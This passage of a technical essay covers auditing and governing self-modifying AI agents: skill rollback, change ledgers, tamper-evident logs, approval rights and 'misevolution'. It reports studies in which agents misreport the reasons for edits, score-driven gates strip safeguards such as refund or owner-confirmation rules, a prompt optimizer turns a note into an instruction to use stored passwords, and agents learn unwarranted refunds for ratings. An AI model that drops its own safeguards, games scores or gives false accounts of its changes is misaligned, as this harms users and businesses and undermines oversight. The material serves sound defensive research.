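Hermes Agent supports both methods. It saves a compressed copy of the skills folder before a consolidation pass, in which a model merges and rewrites skills. The command `hermes curator rollback` restores the newest copy. Before replacing the folder, Hermes also saves the current skills so the user can undo the rollback.

To reverse a single change, the user runs the same command with the identifier of a ledger entry. Each entry lists the affected files with their hashes before and after the change, and Hermes stores the contents separately. Hermes restores the files that the change touched, removes any that the change created, and leaves the rest of the folder alone. Here too, it saves the current state first. If it can't, for example because the disk is full, it changes nothing. Nous Research describes rollback of the whole folder as working the same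 way.

Hermes is less strict about ordinary edits. If it can't record an edit in the ledger, it makes the edit anyway, and the user can't later reverse it from the ledger. Automatic snapshots are also rarer than a user might expect, because consolidation is off by default and the routine archiving of unused skills doesn't trigger a snapshot. With consolidation on, Hermes keeps two snapshots by default, so the last one from before a faulty consolidation pass could be gone about two weeks later, after two more passes.

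Both methods restore only skills. Memory entries that refer to a newer version of a skill stay in place, and the documentation mentions no test of the restored skills.

Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes a separate Hermes command for restoring project files. The feature is off by default. When the user restores a checkpoint, Hermes skips any file that the user has edited since Hermes last wrote it, unless the user asks for a full restore. Hermes refuses a full restore if the checkpoint contains a nested repository whose files Hermes never copied. The skills documentation doesn't mention a check for later edits, so undoing Monday's edit to a skill file presumably also erases Wednesday's edit to it.

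### An earlier version under new conditions

Rolling back only helps if the earlier version still works. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when conditions change after a version has passed its tests.

The test bed uses small programs that decide whether to carry out a protected action. The four kinds of task are reading data during a session, writing files inside a permitted folder, using an approved tool, and acting on a user's consent. Each test is a sequence of requests mixed with events such as the revocation of a permission. The environment records every action itself, so a program can't hide an unauthorized one. A program is unsafe if it does anything unauthorized. To be fully correct, it must also complete all the permitted work, so a program that refuses everything fails.

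In each round, a language model writes two revisions of an existing program, usually with instructions to make it more efficient. The system then chooses which program runs next. The original program, called the founder, is correct but inefficient because it checks permission before every action. In the experiments with changed conditions, a full check uses 12 units of resources, while asking whether a permission's version number has changed uses one. A more efficient program can therefore remember the last answer and repeat the full check only when the number changes. This version passes all the initial tests.

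After the fourth round, the researchers make permission also depend on something outside the local record, such as a second permission further up a chain. If someone revokes the upper permission, the local version number stays the same, so the program that relies on that number keeps acting without authority. The founder checks permission every time and remains correct.

The researchers ran 72 such histories with three models. When the conditions changed, 22 of the programs in use were unsafe, 21 had other faults and 29 were fully correct. The unsafe programs all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. All 72 founders were still fully correct.

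### Old scores and current tests

A system that archives its earlier programs could recover by choosing a better one. To test this, the researchers ran another 48 histories using parts of two self-improvement systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which store programs with their scores. This time the change came after the eighth round.

When the system chose programs by their stored scores, it kept the same unsafe ones through round 100 in 22 of the 48 histories, although each of those 22 archives contained a correct program. When it instead tested the stored programs under the new conditions, it chose a program that passed every ordinary test in each of the 48 histories.

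In one history, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. The system kept choosing it even though the archive already held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the model had written any new code.

The researchers then used the 72 histories again to separate two decisions: which program the model edits next and which one runs. They required current tests for one decision, both or neither, and used stored results for any decision that didn't require current tests. The last two columns give the number of rounds after the change, out of 432.

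| What must pass current tests | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Rounds editing an unsafe program | Rounds running an unsafe program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 32 | 47 | 132 |
| Only the program to edit | 22 | 32 | 0 | 132 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 72 | 46 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the program chosen for editing did not protect users, because the system kept running the unsafe program while the model worked from safe code. Testing the program chosen to run ended the unsafe actions, even when the model was still editing a bad version. In 123 of the 132 unsafe rounds under the old scores, a new revision that passed the current tests was already available, so the problem was the choice of program rather than the model's ability to write a repair.

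### Keep, fall back or pause

When the tests reject every candidate, many systems keep the current version, even though it has just failed too. Zhang and colleagues compared this with falling back to the founder, using the same failed programs, proposals and test results, with no change in conditions. Starting from 42 failed programs, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no passing candidate in 6 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 8. In all 14 cases, keeping the current version left an unsafe program running, while falling back to the founder restored safety.

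A separate analysis of 432 recorded choices found 25 in which nothing passed. In those 25, keeping the current version left an unsafe program in use 14 times and a program with other faults 11 times, while the founder was correct every time. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three histories, so they show that the problem occurs but are a poor guide to how common it is.

The founder was a reliable version to roll back to here because the conditions had stayed the same. When conditions change, a version's past success is weak evidence that it will still work. For each of the 72 histories, the researchers took the most recent version that had passed the complete old test suite and ran it under the new conditions. Of these versions, 37 were fully correct, 20 were unsafe and 15 had other faults.

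In another 24 histories, the researchers added a receipt requirement that made every stored program wrong, even the founder. The model needed one round to produce a correct program in 23 of these histories and two rounds in the other. During that extra round, the system ran an unsafe program under the rule of keeping the current version, but paused under the alternative rule.

These results support one rule for choosing what to run. Let H contain the current version, the new candidates and all stored versions, and let T be today's tests. The system may run only a version from

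E = {v in H : v passes every test in T}.

If E contains several versions, the system can choose the cheapest. If E is empty, the system pauses until a person or the model produces a version that passes. A rollback target needs a new test even if it passed last week. For an agent with many components, v has to be the whole combination of components, because testing `deploy` alone would have missed the fault in `announce`.

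The rule still allowed programs to improve. In the main experiment, with 288 histories of 12 rounds each and no change in conditions, rollback to versions that passed current tests cut running costs by an average of 43.5%, and all 288 final programs were fully correct. A looser system, which tested only half the cases for the first three rounds and kept the current version when everything failed, cut running costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its final programs were fully correct.

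An older version can also be a better starting point for a repair. In the experiment with 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after the three models that had produced them spent six rounds editing the current code, compared with one when the models edited the founder. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of this difference, and stronger models repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

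### Objections to the rule

The rule's reliability depends on the current tests. The researchers checked this with 64 extra test sequences for each kind of change, which they never used to choose programs or guide the model. These sequences combined longer chains of permissions with interleaved requests. After 60 rounds, all 48 programs chosen with updated scores passed the ordinary tests, but the extra tests showed that 3 were unsafe and 2 had other faults. By comparison, 25 were unsafe when chosen with old scores. In the run of 100 rounds, 6 programs were unsafe with updated scores and 24 with old scores. Updating the scores therefore prevented most of the failures, but up to one in eight approved programs was still unsafe.

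One of these programs stored separate answers for requests A and B but only one version number for both. After a change in permissions, checking A updated the number, and the program then treated its old answer for B as current. The ordinary tests missed this order of events. New revisions can also bring a problem back. In one history, the program was correct at round 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93.

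The experiment was also easier than real maintenance because the researchers supplied new tests at the moment the conditions changed. Maintainers may not notice that another company has changed how its permissions work until something goes wrong. Until then, the unsafe program will keep passing the old tests and will be allowed to run under the rule.

Tests can also become useless or wrong. Wang and Qi found that a model judging the balance of training data gave the same score in all 40 runs in its normal setting, however unbalanced the data was. They detected this when they removed the information about balance from its input and the score did not change. Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct. The resulting tests blocked 31% of correct fixes, or 8% when the system could retire outdated tests. Under a strict pausing rule, one outdated test could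 stop a working system.

Pausing the agent also stops permitted work. The study measured pauses in rounds, so it doesn't show how many hours or orders a business would lose. If the components are separable, the maintainer can often retire the failing skill instead of pausing the agent, provided the reduced set passes the tests. Where stopping would be dangerous, the maintainer should prepare and test a reduced set in advance.

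When each program handled only one batch of work before the next revision, testing cost more than the cheaper programs saved. At 100 batches per program, the total cost with validated rollback was about 35% below the founder's.

The test bed is small, its tasks have clear rules, and most of its experiments start with a correct founder. The failures also depended on the model and task. On Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, old scores left 12 of 24 final programs unsafe, and there the problem appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In simulated airline and retail conversations, validated rollback had no clear benefit. Successes fell from 176 to 167 of 320 conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. The matched comparisons are good evidence that old scores and keeping a rejected version can prolong a failure, but they are not good evidence of how often this happens in products.

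Agents' results vary between runs, so applying the rule to text skills would also require repeating each test and setting a minimum success rate, which would lengthen any pause.

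## What the log must record

A maintainer can restore an earlier version, or trace what a bad entry influenced, only if the system has kept the right records. The main one is the ledger, a log with a separate record of every change to a component. Version control records who edited a file and when, but Li points out that it doesn't record which run, test or signal from live use justified the change. The maintainer usually can't ask the author of a learned component either, because the author was a model in a session that has ended.

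### Six questions

The fields follow from what a maintainer will later need to find out.

| Question | What to record | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Component, revision, and a hash of every file before and after | The name, which stays the same after an edit |
| Who or what changed it? | The program or person, the session, and the approver | "Agent", when several agents share a store |
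| On what evidence? | The rule or test, with results with and without the component | "Improves reliability" |
| From which sources? | Every run, entry and outside document in the prompt when the model wrote the text | Only the sources that the model lists |
| What was active when a given output appeared? | An identifier for the active set, in the ledger and in each run's record | The date of the output |
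| How can someone reverse it? | The earlier contents, and other components that must change too | A hash, from which nobody can recover the text |

Determining which components were active during a run requires two logs, the ledger and the run's record. The ledger shows what the system could load after each change, but a session that began before a change may still be using the old set. Each run's record should therefore contain the identifier of its active set, the base model's version label and the components the agent actually loaded. A maintainer can then look up the exact revisions in the ledger.

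The sources listed in a log entry should include material from outside the system. Anthropic warns that a web page or a tool's output can trick an agent into writing malicious content to its memory. An entry that names only the session wouldn't show that the agent had read that page or output.

### Six entries for one skill

Suppose the retail assistant described earlier learns a skill called `check-eligibility`. The hashes below are shortened.

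```
Entry 1041: CREATED, 2 March 2026
  Change      none -> revision 1 (hash 7c1e), candidate
  Actor       retail assistant, session 4471
  Evidence    12 runs recommended changing an ineligible order
  Sources     those 12 runs; memory entry 88 (returns policy)
  Active set  S-40, unchanged
  Reversal    discard revision 1

Entry 1046: ADMITTED, 4 March 2026
  Change      revision 1 (7c1e), candidate -> active
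  Actor       release program; approver M. Ortiz, for hash 7c1e
  Evidence    200 held-out tasks: 168 passed with skill, 141 without
  Sources     test report 310
  Active set  S-40 -> S-41
  Reversal    retire revision 1; check work derived from it

Entry 1193: EDITED, 11 May 2026
  Change      revision 1 (7c1e) -> revision 2 (b902)
  Actor       background review, session 5207;
              approver M. Ortiz, for hash b902
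  Evidence    200 new tasks: 181 passed with revision 2,
              166 with revision 1, 143 with neither
  Sources     revision 1; run 5120; test report 355
  Active set  S-63 -> S-64
  Reversal    run current tests on 7c1e, then restore it

Entry 1388: RETIRED, 20 August 2026
  Change      revision 2 (b902), active -> retired
  Actor       maintenance program
  Evidence    rule 4: 30 days without use; last use 21 July
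  Sources     usage log
  Active set  S-97 -> S-98
  Reversal    run current tests on b902, then restore it

Entry 1502: RESTORED, 14 October 2026
  Change      revision 2 (b902), retired -> active
  Actor       M. Ortiz
  Evidence    current tests: 179 of 200 passed with skill, 150 without
  Sources     archived copy of b902; test report 412
  Active set  S-120 -> S-121
  Reversal    retire revision 2; check work derived from it

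Entry 1549: DELETED, 3 November 2026
  Change      revision 2 (b902), active -> deleted
  Actor       privacy officer
  Evidence    erasure request 77: text quotes a customer's address
  Sources     request 77; ledger search for run 5120
  Active set  S-131 -> S-132
  Reversal    impossible; revision 1 is still in the archive
```

Entry 1193 combines the draft and the admission of revision 2. A system that stores candidates separately would write two entries.

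The sources field matters most at the end. The customer's request concerned the conversation in run 5120, and the privacy officer found the skill by searching the field for that number. Without the field, the officer would have had to read every component for traces of one customer.

The hashes also help to find missing entries. Each entry's starting hash should match the ending hash of the skill's previous entry. If entry 1388 had started from a hash other than b902, someone must have changed the file without recording it. This check misses an unrecorded change that someone reversed before the next entry.

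### Hermes Agent's ledger

Hermes writes a ledger entry when the curator, the agent's skill tool or one of the user's skill commands changes a skill. The entry contains the actor (`curator`, `agent` or `user`), one of ten actions, the evidence, and the before and after hashes that rollback relies on, according to Nous Research. Hermes stores file contents by hash, so a hundred entries involving the same unchanged file need only one copy. It also leaves the ledger out of its snapshots, so restoring an old snapshot doesn't erase the entries written since.

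The evidence field is the weakest. For a deletion, it records whether another skill absorbed the deleted one. For other changes, it records little more than the session's identifier, when available. A user can find out what changed and reverse it, but has to read the session to learn why.

The curator uses a separate label, `created_by`, to decide which skills it may manage. Despite its name, the label doesn't record authorship. A user can hand over a skill with the `adopt` command, which sets the label to `agent` even if a person wrote the skill. In Nous Research's example library of 155 skills, 34 are older than the label, and nobody can tell from the record who wrote them.

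### Making a change depend on its entry

Nous Research calls the ledger "telemetry, never a gate", so Hermes makes a change even when it can't record it. There is a good case for this on a personal computer. Otherwise, a full disk or damaged log file would stop the agent from saving anything it learned, which may be worse for the user than a missing entry. It would also block removals, so a skill that was deleting files would stay active while the log was unavailable.

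The drawback is that a missing entry no longer shows that nothing changed. Logging may also fail during the changes that most need a record. An agent stuck in a loop can fill the disk while it writes bad skills, and an attacker can fill the disk on purpose. The experiment with missing links in MemoRepair showed that even small gaps matter.

Any change that lets the agent do something new, or destroys something nobody can recreate, should wait until its log entry is written, as a rollback in Hermes already does. That covers admitting or restoring a component, editing an active one, widening permissions and deleting the last copy. Retiring an ordinary skill can go ahead while the log is down, provided the system records it afterwards. Retiring a rule that forbids an action should wait, because it gives the agent more freedom. Hermes's choice is defensible for an assistant that formats one person's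 reports, but not for an agent that makes payments or shares its skills with other users.

Even a strict system can crash between writing the entry and making the change. Databases handle this by recording the intended change, making it, and then confirming it. After a crash, a program can compare the component's current hash with the two hashes in the unconfirmed entry to see whether the change happened.

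Hermes also limits the ledger's size. When the file exceeds 5 MB, Hermes compacts it. If that isn't enough, it drops the oldest entries and any stored contents that no remaining entry needs. A log can't grow forever on a user's disk, few people will look up a two-year-old edit, and old entries may hold personal data longer than necessary.

But the oldest entries include the creation and admission of the components that have lasted longest. The more changes the agent makes, the sooner these entries disappear. If an entry takes about 1 KB, the file holds some 5,000 entries, enough for about eight months at 20 changes a day but less than six days at Ratchet's pace. A burst of trivial edits could therefore push out the record of an important one.

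The system would do better to keep a component's log entries for as long as the component, an archived copy or anything derived from it exists, and to move them to cheaper storage if space runs short. If it does remove entries, it should add a new one that records their range and the hash of the last entry removed. Hermes users can avoid the problem by setting the limit to zero, which turns the limit off.

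### Version history in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic limits history by age instead of size. It keeps every version of a memory entry for 30 days, and keeps the recent versions of an existing entry for longer. A deleted entry's history may disappear after 30 days unless the developer exports it. That is a short time for tracing an entry's influence, since the skill in the worked example had been in use for months before anyone noticed the address.

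There is no restore command, so a developer rolls back by reading the old version and saving its text as a new version. The history then shows the rollback as another change. A program can also make an update conditional on the hash of the text it read, which prevents it from overwriting changes made since then.

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of actor: an agent's session, an API key (a program's access credential), a human user, and a service account. If an agent changes a memory, the version identifies the session but not the person or key that started it. Anthropic explains in its code library's comments that attribution shows "who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible". A developer can look up the session, but a company using these agents still needs its own record of who is responsible for each agent, key and service account.

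A version has 13 fields, and none is for evidence or sources. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promises that developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. That is enough for a note from one conversation, but dreaming can merge lessons from many sessions, and no field records which sessions support the merged text. A developer who uses dreaming should at least save a list of the sessions each job read.

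### A permanent record and a duty to erase

Privacy law can require a company to erase someone's personal data, while other laws require it to keep logs. Deleting a memory entry in Claude Managed Agents leaves its text in the earlier versions. Anthropic therefore offers redaction, which removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed what and when. It suggests redaction for leaked secrets, personal data and users' deletion requests. A developer can't redact an entry's current version without first replacing the text or deleting the entry.

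According to Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version*, redacting a version clears its text, size, hash and path. The path is the entry's folder and file name, which could contain a customer's name. The identifiers, the time, the kind of change and the original actor remain, along with who redacted the version and when. The developer still has to find other copies, including exported versions, session transcripts and anything the agent derived from the entry.

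Even when a user purges an archived skill, Hermes first saves a copy of its contents so that the user can restore it. Someone who needs the text erased would have to delete that copy too.

Redaction makes some later investigations impossible, because nobody can read what an agent had stored when it made a harmful decision. A company could also redact an embarrassing entry and claim it did so to protect privacy. The record would show that someone had removed the text, but not whether that was the real reason.

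A partial solution is to keep the hash as well as the metadata. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that encrypts the detailed contents of each log row and calculates the row's hash from a digest (a hash) of those contents. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted contents and logs the redaction. The rows, digests and decisions remain, so an auditor can still check that nobody has altered the log. If a copy of the erased text turns up in a backup, the auditor can compare its hash with the stored digest to check whether it is the same text.

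But a hash can reveal short, predictable text. If an entry reads "Anna Berg is allergic to penicillin," someone with a list of 10,000 customers and 500 allergies can hash all five million combinations in seconds and see which one matches. They could recover the text behind hash b902 in the worked example the same way if revision 2 differs from the surviving revision 1 only by the customer's address.

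If a secret random value is added to the text before hashing and destroyed along with the text, nobody can use the hash to check guesses about what the text said. Nobody can use it to identify a surviving copy either. Anthropic prevents guessing by removing the hash, which also means it can't be used to identify copies. An ordinary hash is fine for a long procedure that mentions nobody, but for entries about people it is safer to destroy the random value or the hash. Keeping personal text in a separate store, with only identifiers in the ledger, avoids most of this difficulty.

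### Hash chains, signatures and outside storage

Tamper evidence means that a later reader can detect changes to the log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, n, e_n),

where e_n is the content of entry n and H is the hash function. If someone changes the test results in entry 1046, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to the next entry.

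Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash. Computing the hashes with a secret key prevents this, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which a keyed chain with ten entries per log exposed all 500 tampering attempts, including changed, deleted, reordered and forged entries. Digital signatures also let outsiders check entries without being able to create new ones. Neither method helps if the agent can use the key, because it can then sign false entries.

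The deletions in that test came from the middle of the log. Removing entries from the end is harder to detect because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Someone could drop entry 1549, and the rest of the log would still pass the check. To detect this, an auditor needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from another source.

The log should therefore be in storage where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Hermes keeps its ledger inside the skills folder, where an agent with general file access could presumably edit it. Even with separate storage, the agent's operator can still change the log, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. The operator can send the log's latest hash to an outside timestamping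 service or public log without revealing any entries. If it does so every day, it can secretly rewrite only the entries written since it last sent a hash.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A chain protects only the entries added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly does not guarantee that every event is recorded.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Even without interference, another coding agent, SWE-agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers audited kept a record that an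 outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Their remedy is a second record, kept by a separate program that logs the messages between the agent software and the model, the processes that start and the files that change. Comparing the two exposed all 28 false records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The second record needed about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it was used to check.

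Dai and colleagues studied records of runs, but their method should also work for logs of component changes. The messages sent to the model contain the text of each skill and memory entry it receives, so an outside copy of those messages shows which skills and entries reached the model, even if the agent's own log omits them. Adapters don't appear in the prompt, so the server that loads them has to record which ones it uses. A separate program that watches the skills folder could catch edits that were never logged.

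Approvals need an independent record too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a company claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires an approval for each recipient and attachment on the server that issues permissions. The agent's chat interface logs a user's confirmation of one email, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. Proving such a claim is much harder because it requires an independent record of every email. For a skill, the system where the approver signs in should record the approval, and the approval should include the skill's exact hash.

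### The recorded reason

None of these methods can prove that the recorded reason for a change was the real one. Suppose the background review removes a step from `check-eligibility` that asks customers to confirm, and gives the reason as "shorter instructions". The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the outside record shows that the model wrote those words. The model may still have removed the step because it lowered the agent's score. The model need not be lying, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match what led to the edit. People's reasons have the same limit, and Zhao notes that even a complete set of records can't show what an approver understood or intended.

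Readers can easily take such statements at face value. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to describe the 14 runs whose records contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. The model flagged all 14 records only when they asked it directly whether the record was faithful.

The ledger should therefore keep the model's stated reasons separate from grounds that someone can check. An auditor can check "30 days without use" against a usage log, and can rerun the tests behind entry 1046 if the test report lists the tasks, the model and the active set. The auditor can also find the missing confirmation step by comparing two revisions, whatever reason the model gave. If the system admits changes only on grounds that someone can check, a false explanation can't get a component admitted.

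The log also has to include failed tests, rejected candidates and components that met a retirement rule but stayed in use. Without these, the recorded reasons for a change can be accurate and still hide a selective choice. For example, an agent could test a skill ten times and record only the best result, or a maintenance program could find 40 skills unused for 30 days and retire only the one that limits what the agent may do.

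## Who may add, retire and restore components

A complete log would show that a maintenance program had retired only the skill that limits its agent, but by then the change would already have been made. To prevent it, the system has to control who can retire skills.

Every change to a component involves four powers: proposing, evaluating, approving and executing it. Chen and colleagues separate similar steps in their formal model of a self-updating agent. One mechanism produces candidate updates, each candidate has a usefulness score and an authorization condition, and a separate operator commits the chosen update. They summarize the reason as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". A high score is evidence that a change helps with the tested tasks, but permission may depend on factors the score doesn't measure.

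| Power | What its holder does | What can go wrong if the proposer also holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Drafts an addition, edit, retirement or restoration | Nothing yet, since a proposal has no effect |
| Evaluate | Measures what the change does | It picks tests that the change will pass |
| Approve | Decides whether to allow the change, including on grounds that no test measures | A good score becomes permission |
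| Execute | Installs the approved revision and nothing else | It installs a different revision, or doesn't wait for approval |

If one process can propose, test, approve and install changes, a single mistake can affect every step. A model that wrongly classifies a confirmation step as useless may propose removing it from a skill, test the shorter skill on tasks where confirmation makes no difference, then approve and install it. Splitting the work among several calls to the same model helps only partly, because each call may repeat the mistake.

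Some of the four holders can be programs. If a person has approved a class of changes in advance, the agent can propose a change in that class, a test program can evaluate it, and a passing result can count as approval. An installer, the only program that can write to the active set, then accepts only the exact version that passed, identified by its hash.

### The refund rule

Suppose an online shop's agent has learned the rule "ask before refunding more than 500 dollars", and the system retires whatever lowers its success score. Five premises lead to the rule's retirement:

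1. The system counts a refund request as a success if the customer gets the money during the conversation.
2. The rule makes some requests fail. Of 50 large refunds in a month, the manager approves 38 in time, refuses 2 as unjustified, and doesn't answer the other 10 before the customer leaves.
3. The score misses the harm that the rule prevents. Without the rule, the agent would pay all 50, and the 2 unjustified refunds would count as successes because the shop notices the loss only weeks later.
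4. The system compares similar cases with and without the rule, and measures a success rate of 76% with it and 100% without it.
5. The system retires any component that reliably lowers the score.

The rule really does lower the score, so the system retires it even without a malicious model or an unlucky sample. Collecting more evidence can keep a useful skill from being retired after a run of bad luck, but it makes this rule's retirement more certain.

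*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested nearly the same case. In a simulated operations service, an agent clears old entries from a system, and one of its four safeguards is to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. Each round, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard, and a gate accepted the deletion only if the agent then completed significantly more tasks. They also made some owners fail to reply, so that asking lowered success by 15 percentage points. When the gate judged each deletion on 20 tasks, all six systems caused harm in at most 5% of the tasks designed to provoke it. When the gate used 40 tasks, all six exceeded that limit, because the larger test was better at detecting the gain from not asking. The researchers planted these deletions, so the results show how gates respond, not how often agents try to remove safeguards.

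### Counting the prevented harm

One remedy is to include the prevented harm in the score. Suppose a correct outcome earns 1 point, an unanswered request earns 0 and an unjustified refund loses w points. With the rule, the system gets 40 points, for 38 proper refunds and 2 proper refusals. Without it, the system gets 48 − 2w. The rule survives if w is greater than 4, which means an unjustified refund must count for more than four correct outcomes. Someone other than the system being scored should choose that weight.

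The maintainer also has to find out how much harm the rule prevents, which is difficult because the harm doesn't happen while the rule works. Running stored cases with and without the rule would give an estimate, but this method fails when safeguards overlap. If the agent also checks whether each order is eligible for a refund, removing the $500 rule may cause no visible harm, even though the system then depends entirely on the eligibility check.

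So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked". In a second environment, where the agent's notes contained another user's password, they let a gate use 120 extra runs to check each version for harm. None of the six systems ended up unprotected, whereas five of six did under a gate that only counted completed tasks. But five of the six systems checked for harm were one deletion away from losing protection. When the researchers gave the final instructions to a weaker model, it misused passwords in 21% of runs, compared with none of 80 runs with the original safeguards.

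Another gate tests a change by removing each remaining safeguard in turn, and accepts the change only if the system stays safe every time. It needed a similar amount of extra testing and lowered the weaker model's misuse to 4%. In the operations service, the gate kept three safeguards, each of which used up some of the agent's few permitted steps, and success on harmless tasks fell by 35 points.

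### Protecting the rule

Exempting the rule from automatic retirement lowers success less. In the operations service, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six systems protected and lowered success by 5 points, but the gate could still delete the other safeguards.

However, freezing a rule's text doesn't stop other text from undermining it. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, a published program that optimizes prompts, three times. It kept the password rules word for word each time, but in two runs it rewrote a note into an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. A weaker model then misused passwords in 2 of 40 trials with one rewrite and 5 of 40 with the other. The refund agent could similarly learn a skill that splits a $900 refund into two of $450. The best way to protect the refund limit is to move it from the agent's memory to the payment server, which can refuse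 to pay more than $500 per order without approval.

Many restrictions can't move like this because no program can reliably detect when they apply. An example is a rule to ask for help when a customer seems confused. The system can propose retiring such a rule and supply evidence, but only a person should be able to approve the retirement. That person may still trust the score too much and approve a request after reading that "this rule lowers success by 24 points", so the request should also list the refunds that the manager refused.

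The system also has to recognize when a change affects a restriction. "Refund regular customers at once" cancels the $500 rule for many large orders, even though it looks like a helpful preference. Judging a change by its effects is safer than judging it by its label. If the changed agent, tested on a set of stored cases, does anything it previously refused to do or asked about first, the change loosens a restriction and needs a person's approval.

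The right approver therefore depends on what the change does:

| Change | Who can approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add an ordinary skill | A program, if a person has approved the class | The tests cover the likely faults |
| Retire an ordinary skill | A program | The user can restore it |
| Restore a skill retired for disuse | A program, after current tests | The old results may no longer apply |
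| Restore a skill retired for causing harm | A person | The tests may have missed that harm before |
| Add a restriction | A program, until a person reviews it | A mistake blocks work, but people will notice |
| Weaken, override or retire a restriction | A person | The score may not show the harm |
| Put back a restriction retired by mistake | A program, immediately | Waiting prolongs the danger |

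### Exemptions that go stale

A serious objection is that permanent exemptions accumulate. Each incident adds a protected rule, and people are reluctant to remove one in case another incident follows. At two a month, the agent would have 120 protected rules after five years. Rules can also become outdated. Prices may rise until the $500 limit catches ordinary refunds, or the manager may leave and the questions go to an inbox that nobody reads. The exemption prevents automatic retirement, which might otherwise have removed such a rule.

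The objection is a good reason to give every exemption an owner, a stated purpose and a review date. If the date passes without a review, the refund rule should stay in force while the system reminds the owner, because an outdated limit mostly causes delays, while a missing one loses money. If delay is the greater danger, as with a rule that postpones emergency repairs, the exemption can lapse instead. At each review, the owner can check what the rule has blocked and test the agent with the rule turned off, both with the overlapping safeguards on and with them off.

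Hermes Agent has a list of built-in skills that can't be archived, but the list is now empty. Its original entry, `plan`, came off when Nous Research turned the skill into a built-in command.

### Pins, write approval and ownership in Hermes Agent

By default, Hermes lets its model change skills without approval. A user can add protection through several settings, but each covers only part of the problem.

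A pin stops the curator from archiving a skill and stops the agent's skill tool from deleting it. The agent can still patch a pinned skill, and the background review can rewrite it, so either could remove a line that requires confirmation. Nous Research allows these edits so that the agent can keep improving the skill. A pin therefore helps a user keep a useful procedure but doesn't protect a restriction within it. To prevent edits, the user can set file permissions that stop Hermes from writing to the folder, as Nous Research recommends for shared skills that must stay read-only.

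Write approval covers edits only if they go through the agent's skill tool. Held changes survive a restart, and the user can compare the old and new text before deciding. In chat apps, however, Hermes shortens long comparisons, so someone approving a change on a phone may not see which line is missing. The user can also approve all held changes with one command.

Memory entries have their own approval setting, so a refund rule stored in memory needs that setting turned on as well. The curator's routine archiving runs in a separate program that doesn't use the skill tool, so write approval presumably doesn't stop it. A skill that contains an important restriction therefore needs both a pin and write approval.

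Nous Research calls the ownership flag, `created_by`, "a policy flag, not a provenance claim", and Hermes never infers ownership from usage. Even thousands of edits by the agent would show only that it maintains a skill, not that it created the skill, and if Hermes guessed ownership automatically, it would eventually archive someone's own work. This is a sensible precaution, but the flag restricts archiving and not edits.

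### Misevolution

Agents can also develop unsafe habits from experience that looks harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs three times and store strategies from that work, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding the strategies also made the prompt longer, which may account for some of the change.

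The researchers also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In these histories, a shortcut, such as refunding customers who hadn't asked, had earned good feedback. Seven models given these histories acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to encourage this behavior, so the 71.8% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

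A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service was closer to ordinary use. The agent behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then started using refunds to get good ratings. A reviewer who checked its behavior at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 40 cases on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the models acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases when they had the histories. Without the histories, nine of those ten never acted unsafely, and the other did so in 10% of cases. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never acted unsafely in any of the four areas. Each area had about ten cases, so a difference of 10 percentage points represents about one case.

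Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in a test where agents wrote a tool for one task, stored it, and then faced a similar but more sensitive task. The 11 models reused their tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of 25 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 40%. A model that handles stored memories safely may therefore still need separate checks on the tools it writes.

Warning the agent helped only somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the 2026 follow-up, a warning in the prompt lowered unsafe behavior in customer service by at most 30 points, but in sales two models behaved less safely with the warning.

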